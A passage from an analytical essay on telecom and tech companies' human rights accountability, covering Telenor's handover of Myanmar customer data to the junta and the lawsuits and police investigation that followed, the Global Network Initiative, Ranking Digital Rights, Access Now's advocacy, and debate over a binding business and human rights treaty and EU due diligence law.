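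Solomon was right about the owners. The Norwegian National Contact Point handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to its *Final Statement* (2025), the military junta approved the sale on condition that a local partner held the majority. The partner, Shwe Byain Phyu Group, had close ties to the junta, and Telenor never spoke to the group. As far as the Contact Point knew, the contract with M1 contained no human rights terms. The interception equipment, which Telenor had installed but refused to activate, went with the business when the sale closed in March 2022.

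If Telenor had halted the sale, it would still have faced orders to intercept calls, which would have broken sanctions. Switching off the network would have cut off 18 million people. Telenor said that staff who deleted customer data could have faced execution. Telenor and SOMO, which had complained to the Contact Point on behalf of 474 Myanmar organisations, agreed that every option Telenor considered carried severe risks.

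The Contact Point mainly criticized Telenor's preparation. Telenor had no exit plan before the coup, and the impact assessment it later supplied covered abandonment and insolvency but not the sale it made. With an earlier plan, it could probably have done more to protect people. Telenor (2025) replied that exit planning before entering a market became a formal part of human rights frameworks only in 2022 or 2023. That may be true of formal standards, but Micek and Landale had published their withdrawal factors years earlier, and the army had shown what it was willing to do when it persecuted the Rohingya in 2017.

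The Contact Point also faulted Telenor for systematically putting its employees' safety ahead of its customers'. According to OECD Watch, which follows such complaints, the Contact Point found that Telenor therefore did almost nothing to reduce the danger to customers, when it could, for example, have helped them make their communications safer. Telenor answered that no employer can give instructions that put employees' lives at direct risk. This is a good answer to the charge that local staff should have defied the army, but a weaker one to the charge about helping customers, since Telenor might have provided some of that help from Norway.

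### Claims for remedy from Telenor

The claims concern what Telenor did before the sale as much as the sale itself. The Contact Point found that after the coup Telenor complied with every junta request for historical customer data. Hasselgård and Nordahl reported for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the data included call logs, identity numbers and last known locations (*Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*, 2026). One of the customers was the opposition politician Phyo Zeya Thaw, whom the junta arrested within weeks and later hanged.

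The first attempt at remedy was mediation between Telenor and SOMO. In 2022 they agreed to explore a "digital security relief mechanism", a kind of fund for people in Myanmar whose data put them at risk. It resembles the fund in step 10. The talks stalled over questions Micek and Landale had left open. The complainants wanted Telenor to pay $180 million, or $10 for each former customer, partly for emergency grants and safer ways to communicate. Telenor thought the fund should only raise awareness of digital risks. The last mediation session, planned for spring 2024, never took place. The Contact Point cannot order compensation. It recommended that Telenor help pay for a fund, but Telenor has promised only to keep exploring the idea.

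Step 2 has also been tried. Telenor kept a hotline open for former employees who feared reprisals for having worked there. When they were afraid to use it, Telenor offered pseudonyms, encrypted calls and meetings in Thailand. According to the complainants, the former employees still refused because the auditor worked for Telenor and they feared exposure. They offered anonymous written accounts instead, but Telenor insisted on interviews. Moving a complaints procedure abroad evidently doesn't help much if people distrust whoever runs it.

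On 8 April 2026 a Swedish nonprofit, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, filed a class action in Norway. The suit seeks €9,000 for each customer whose data Telenor shared, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Telenor lawsuit*. Two further claims concern Phyo Zeya Thaw's execution and another customer's continuing imprisonment. According to SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military*, the plaintiffs know of at least 1,253 phone numbers and allege that the parent company explicitly recommended compliance in some cases. At €9,000 per number, the class claim comes to about €11 million, far less than Telenor received for the business.

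The class action avoids two of the difficulties that Micek and Landale described. With a flat sum for each disclosure, most claimants need not prove that Telenor's data led to their arrest, which would be hard because the Contact Point could say only that the data was probably "part of a puzzle". B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026) explains that the case is opt-out, so people belong to the class unless they ask to leave it. Customers in Myanmar can therefore be part of the case without coming forward, although someone would eventually have to find them to pay them.

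On 17 September, a Norwegian district court allowed the class action to proceed, Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken* reported. Telenor appealed in October, arguing that the case does not meet the legal conditions for a class action. It denies liability, saying that its employees "risked imprisonment, torture or the death penalty" (The Straits Times, *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar*, 2026). Telenor admits that it never refused a demand for data, but it held out against activating the interception equipment, so it had some room to refuse, though perhaps not much. It has also said that it would probably have activated the equipment if anyone had threatened its staff.

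Two days before the ruling, police had searched Telenor's headquarters. B.T.'s *Norsk politi sigter Telenor i sag om data til Myanmars militærstyre* (2026) reports that the criminal police suspect the company of aiding crimes against humanity by handing over the data, and the security service suspects it of breaking sanctions. Telenor has formal suspect status, which in Norway comes before any decision to prosecute. In *Ignore human rights risks, face the consequences*, written for Access Now, Khan and Wai Phyo Myint recalled years of warnings about the sale. But the sale is relevant mainly to the sanctions case, because it included the transfer of the interception equipment. The more serious suspicion concerns data that Telenor handed over while it still owned the network.

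The criminal case may take years. Seglsten (2026), in *Tror etterforskningen av Telenor Myanmar kan ta flere år*, compares it with the case against the oil company Lundin, which faced a complaint of complicity in war crimes in 2010 and was still awaiting judgment in 2026. Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026) reports that one customer has also filed a complaint against Norway with the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors the country's compliance with European market rules. He says Norway failed to protect his data when Telenor sold its Myanmar business.

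Telenor remained associated with the business after selling it. The sale also did not hide who was responsible, partly because Telenor was a well-known company in a country with independent courts and a free press. People harmed by a more obscure seller might have nowhere to seek a remedy.

### B-Tech's papers on remedy

Micek and Landale's Remedy Plan is mostly about what a single telco should do for the people it has harmed. In 2021 the UN Human Rights Office's B-Tech project published papers on remedy that cover technology companies in general. They have much in common with the Remedy Plan because both build on the Guiding Principles' criteria for grievance mechanisms.

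B-Tech's main addition is the idea of a "remedy ecosystem", in which courts, regulators, other public bodies and companies' own procedures support one another. This suits technology products that many companies helped to make, because people harmed by them may not know which companies were involved, unlike a phone customer, who knows the name of her operator.

These routes can also interfere with each other. Telenor asked the Contact Point to suspend its case until the civil claims were over. The Contact Point refused because it was judging Telenor against the OECD guidelines, not the law, and because it wanted work on the relief fund to continue without further delay.

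## Outside scrutiny and binding law

Telenor ended up in court because its customers could use Norwegian law. Most people harmed by a technology company have no similar laws to use. For much of the 2010s, Micek and Access Now therefore worked with outside bodies that can inspect, rank or advise companies but can't give them orders. By 2019, Access Now was also arguing for a treaty.

### The Global Network Initiative

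The Global Network Initiative (GNI) began in 2008, after talks that included Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Its member companies promise to respect free expression and privacy, above all when a government tells them to censor something or hand over data. Every few years they let outsiders check how well they are keeping that promise.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) revised the procedure in 2024, according to its *GNI Annual Report 2024*. An accredited assessor works through a list of questions about the company's procedures and studies real cases, normally eight. A randomly chosen group of GNI members discusses the results with the company and makes a first finding on whether it is implementing GNI's principles in good faith, "with improvement over time". The board then makes the final finding.

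If Northline, the invented mobile operator, belonged to GNI, the assessor could ask who approved the police order for the journalist's call records and whether anyone challenged it. Nobody could learn that from Northline's website. But the members who review assessments must agree not to disclose what they see, so the journalist might never hear the answer. The standard is also lenient, because a company can handle some orders badly and still pass if it is trying and improving. The board makes the final decision, and companies held six of its 12 ordinary seats in 2024.

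Access Now supported GNI as it grew. In 2013 the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue, the telecom companies' own group, began a two-year collaboration with GNI. Access Now had wanted this for some time, but it warned that the companies weren't joining GNI and would be hard to hold to its standards. Its statement quotes Brett Solomon, not Micek. Micek's Access Now profile lists a May 2013 post welcoming Facebook's decision to join GNI.

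In early 2016 seven companies from the industry group became GNI observers for a year. Access Now welcomed them and criticised AT&T for staying out. Access Now wanted all the group's telecom companies to publish transparency reports, undergo GNI's assessments, campaign together and keep working on remedy outside the courts. That July GNI and the industry group jointly condemned internet shutdowns, in what Access Now (2016) called a "strong rebuke".

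The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights took the opposite view of the same agreement and left GNI that week. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), it said that members disagreed about what they could reasonably expect of a company facing government demands, that the board had retreated from checking whether companies met GNI's standards, and that GNI's budget, well under $1 million a year, was too small for the job. The center could accept the telcos as observers, but it objected to fixing the terms of their full membership a year ahead because it believed that would make GNI harder to reform.

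GNI's later growth does more to address the complaint about capacity than the one about accountability. According to Anjum (2026), in *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*, it had 125 members by the end of 2025. It is assessing 14 companies in its current cycle and has opened the assessments to members who aren't on the board. But the full assessments remain confidential, and much of what GNI publishes about them concerns how companies organise their work. Anjum (2026), in *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*, wrote that GNI advised Zoom to set up a dedicated human rights team and MTN to simplify its digital rights handbook for local staff. The advice is sensible, but customers can't learn from it whether either company ever refused an improper order.

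Membership also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Telenor became a full member in 2017, so it belonged to GNI when it gave its customers' records to Myanmar's junta. A company that dislikes the scrutiny can leave. Telefónica left in 2022, and Vodafone and MTN followed in 2024–25, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026). MTN completed its first assessment in 2025, so it must have left around the same time. Vodafone promised to keep following GNI's principles, but GNI no longer checks whether it does.

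It is unclear whether Access Now is a GNI member. It was not on GNI's 2024 board or among the 18 members who joined that year, and its statements read like those of a friendly outsider. But GNI had 106 members by then, so Access Now could still have been one of them.

### Ranking Digital Rights and the letters

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) doesn't need a company's permission to assess it. Its researchers compare what the company publishes with a fixed list of indicators, such as whether the company explains how it handles government demands and whether it offers remedy, and give it a score out of 100. The first index, in November 2015, covered 16 companies, and Google scored highest with 65. By 2025 RDR was scoring more than 300 aspects of company policy (Ranking Digital Rights, 2025).

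Because RDR scores published policies, a company can earn points for a promise it doesn't keep. In the 2026 index of 12 telecom companies, Telenor was one of three that committed to pushing back against shutdown orders they consider inappropriate. Yet in Myanmar it never refused a demand for customer data. A shutdown order is different from a data request, but the promise is weak evidence of what Telenor would do in another military takeover.

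Access Now used the scores to put pressure on companies directly. In April 2016, *Access Now sends digital rights demands to 10 tech and telco chairs* (Micek and Gilbert, 2016) announced letters to the chairs and chief executives of ten companies. The index listed many failings for each company, but Access Now asked each for only a few changes that it could make easily and legally, such as publishing a policy against internet shutdowns. It also asked each company to reply publicly and meet to discuss the changes. In June, Access Now (2016) wrote to the big American firms too, bringing the total to 16. It summed up its demands as "encrypt wherever possible, report wherever meaningful, and provide remedy whenever necessary".

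Six companies answered within weeks. In an Access Now statement, Micek called this "a bold move" and criticised four other companies for their silence. Twelve of the 16 eventually replied, according to the list in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now sends digital rights demands to tech and telco firms*. The four that did not were América Móvil, Bharti Airtel, Etisalat and Tencent.

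Response rates fell in later rounds. Access Now (2018) wrote to 22 companies and heard from 15. Google, which had replied in 2016, did not reply, and neither did Apple. In 2021 only 12 of 26 answered, counting a late reply from MTN that Access Now added to *Checking up on Big Tech* (2021). The longer list explains part of the fall, but only nine of the original 16 replied in 2021, so some companies had stopped answering.

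A company can also reply without changing what it does. In 2021 Access Now gave three examples of what it had learned from the replies. Verizon Media had released an update on how it enforces its advertising policies, Kakao had repeated an existing commitment, and Vodafone had said it was open to suggestions. Only Verizon Media had done anything new, and Access Now did not show that its letter had prompted the update.

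Vodafone is a useful test because Micek alone signed the letter it received in October 2019, and he asked for just one improvement. In the letter, Access Now (2019) urged Vodafone to tell users more about outside requests to block content or shut down networks, and to say where the law prevented this. Vodafone ranked second among the 12 telcos at the time and had fallen to fifth by 2026. Three telcos published figures on government blocking orders, and three published figures on how often they complied with shutdown orders, but Vodafone was in neither group.

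Some companies that ignored Access Now's letters have improved. Etisalat, a phone company in the United Arab Emirates now called e&, did not answer in 2016, 2018 or 2021, but its governance score rose by more than 20 points between 2022 and 2026. Bharti Airtel ignored the same three letters and also made a double-digit gain. RDR thinks one reason may be the EU's rules on sustainability reporting, which multinationals around the world have used as a benchmark. If so, EU law influenced e& more than the letters did. The improvement was mainly on paper, though, in areas such as board oversight and staff training.

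The 2026 results are poor overall, with an average score of 34 out of 100, up from 29 in 2022. All 12 telcos now say they carry out some kind of human rights or risk assessment, but the detail varies widely. Telefónica, still in first place, ended its partnership with BSR on impact assessments and now tells the public less about their scope. Six telcos said, usually in a few lines, that they assess the effects of their AI or algorithms. None said whether customers could keep their data from being used to develop those systems.

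RDR moved from New America, an American think tank, to the World Benchmarking Alliance in January 2024. It has been independent since April 2026, with the nonprofit Superbloom Design as its fiscal sponsor, according to Altiorem's *Ranking Digital Rights*. Four years passed between its last two rankings of telecom companies, and a company can easily dismiss a letter based on a four-year-old score.

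### B-Tech

B-Tech, the UN Human Rights Office's technology project, explains how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies' products and brings companies, governments and rights groups together to discuss it. The results include papers on remedy. B-Tech does not inspect or score companies. According to Digital Watch's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, its project on generative AI also aims to show how the Guiding Principles should guide efforts to understand, reduce and govern the risks. In 2023 B-Tech published a taxonomy that goes through internationally recognised rights and explains how generative AI could harm each. The following year it held a workshop with GNI and others on risk assessments and audits of algorithms.

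AI agents, which act for a user instead of just answering questions, make human rights due diligence harder. In a GNI discussion summarised in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026), Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law explained that an agent can share data between services and delegate tasks to other agents, so a user's initial consent may not cover what happens later. An agent can also build a profile of the user over time. In one study, language models inferred traits such as location and income from anonymised Reddit profiles with up to 85% accuracy.

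Wisniak wanted companies to assess agents separately for each use, with particular attention to policing and immigration enforcement, where the people affected are least able to object. Her organisation wants the assessments to continue for as long as the system is in use, which is close to what Ruggie asked of every company in 2011. Outside checks every few years are poorly suited to this, because an agent's memory and tools may have changed by the next check.

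Access Now has supported B-Tech, but Micek's own contribution is hard to identify. In November 2021 Access Now and the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) brought together 15 technology and telecom companies, seven UN experts and civil society groups. According to ISHR's *New technologies and human rights*, the discussion produced support for B-Tech and a call for more transparent ways for civil society and experts to take part in it. The Chatham House Rule barred participants from revealing who said what, and ISHR's summary does not mention Micek.

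### Access Now's case for a treaty

In 2014 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group of governments to write a binding treaty on business and human rights. The first full text, the Zero Draft, appeared in July 2018. Access Now responded in January 2019 with the post *Four years to a first draft*. Micek's Access Now profile lists the post, so he probably wrote or co-wrote it. *Four years to a first draft* argues that the Guiding Principles were an important first step but leave a gap in accountability because they are voluntary.

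Access Now wanted companies to be open about their human rights impact assessments. The Zero Draft required regular public reporting but set no clear standards for it and did not contain the word "transparency". Access Now pointed out that Britain's Modern Slavery Act already made large companies publish what they were doing about forced labour.

Access Now also wanted the treaty to cover companies that equip governments. The draft covered harm from a company's own activities and from entities under its control. Companies don't control governments, so the draft might not have covered a firm that sold surveillance equipment to one. Access Now gave the example of Dragonfly, Google's project for a censored search app in China. It argued that the state should answer for the abuse and that the company should be held responsible in proportion to its part.

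Access Now recognized a danger in this demand. If companies are liable for what other people do with their services, a repressive government could hold a platform liable for a dissident's post. Access Now therefore wanted no liability where a platform enables people to speak or to exercise other rights. But the same platform can also enable abuses. Access Now's post also calls for accountability for the Myanmar military's use of Facebook to incite genocide, but it offers no test for separating that case from the dissident's. Two possible tests are whether international human rights law protects the speech and whether the company's own systems promoted it.

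On remedy, Access Now asked for an international mechanism alongside national ones, and for companies to run grievance mechanisms as part of due diligence. It said none of these should stop victims from going to court. It complained that the closest the draft came to a path to remedy was a general instruction to states to implement the treaty. This complaint was unfair, because the draft had an article on victims' rights, which listed compensation among the remedies and proposed an international fund. But Access Now was right that the draft gave far more detail on how states would set up the treaty's expert committee than on what the committee would do.

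Finally, Access Now wanted the treaty to cover every company. The Zero Draft applied only to business "of a transnational character" and let states exempt small and medium-sized firms from some duties. Access Now replied that small firms can do grave harm, and named Hacking Team, Cambridge Analytica and NSO Group. These are good examples against the exemption for small firms but weak ones against the limit to transnational business, because all three worked across borders. The exemption was in the article on due diligence, so it might have freed a spyware firm from some due diligence duties without protecting it from a lawsuit.

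### The case for voluntary or narrower rules

The best argument for voluntary rules is that governments accepted them after declining to adopt the Norms, which would have bound companies directly. The proposed treaty would bind only the states that ratify it, and it would achieve much less if the United States and China, home to most of the largest technology companies, stayed out. Each government would also enforce it at home, including governments that order internet shutdowns.

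Liability could also make companies more secretive. If Northline writes a frank assessment of how the police might misuse its call records, a victim's lawyer will want to read it, so Northline's own lawyers may advise against publishing it or even writing it. Access Now wanted both liability and open assessments, but it didn't discuss how liability might discourage companies from being open. The law could reduce the problem by requiring companies to publish their assessments and by counting a serious assessment in a company's favour.

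Ruggie preferred a narrower treaty on the gravest abuses, such as those that amount to international crimes. Governments might agree on such a treaty sooner, and it could cover a case like the one Norwegian police are investigating at Telenor. But it would leave out most of what Access Now complains about, including ordinary censorship, routine surveillance and most shutdowns. Access Now and its partners counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, a record.

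The experience with GNI and RDR weakens the case for relying on voluntary rules alone. Companies have left GNI when they chose to, and fewer of them answer Access Now's letters. This experience is less useful for judging whether a treaty is the right kind of law, since national and European laws can come sooner.

### The treaty talks and the EU directive

The working group produced four more drafts of the treaty between 2019 and 2023, and governments were still negotiating the text at the group's eleventh session in October 2025. From 2019, the drafts covered domestic companies as well as transnational ones, which was one of the things Access Now had wanted.

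The European Union acted faster but later scaled back its law. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024 with GNI's support, requires large companies to find, prevent and end harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and much of their supply chains. In February 2026 the EU narrowed it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, with a separate turnover test for foreign firms. Companies don't have to comply until July 2029. The EU also dropped an EU-wide rule on civil liability, so whether a victim can sue will depend largely on national law.

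Even before these cuts, the directive dealt poorly with the harms that concern Micek most. It mainly covers a company's suppliers. On the customer side, it covers little beyond the distribution, transport and storage of products, so it mostly leaves out what a police force does with an interception system after buying it. Access Now had found a similar gap in the Zero Draft. Spyware firms like NSO Group are also far too small to meet the new thresholds.

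Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to fundamental rights. GNI's assessments suggest that voluntary work can make these risk assessments easier. Google built the new requirements into risk procedures that GNI's principles had helped to shape, and the Wikimedia Foundation drew on a human rights impact assessment from 2020. Under the Act, platforms are still generally not liable for illegal posts they don't know about, which keeps much of the protection Access Now wanted for them. But the Act doesn't require phone networks to assess these risks, so it would not have made Telenor or Vodafone study what a government might do with their customers' call records.
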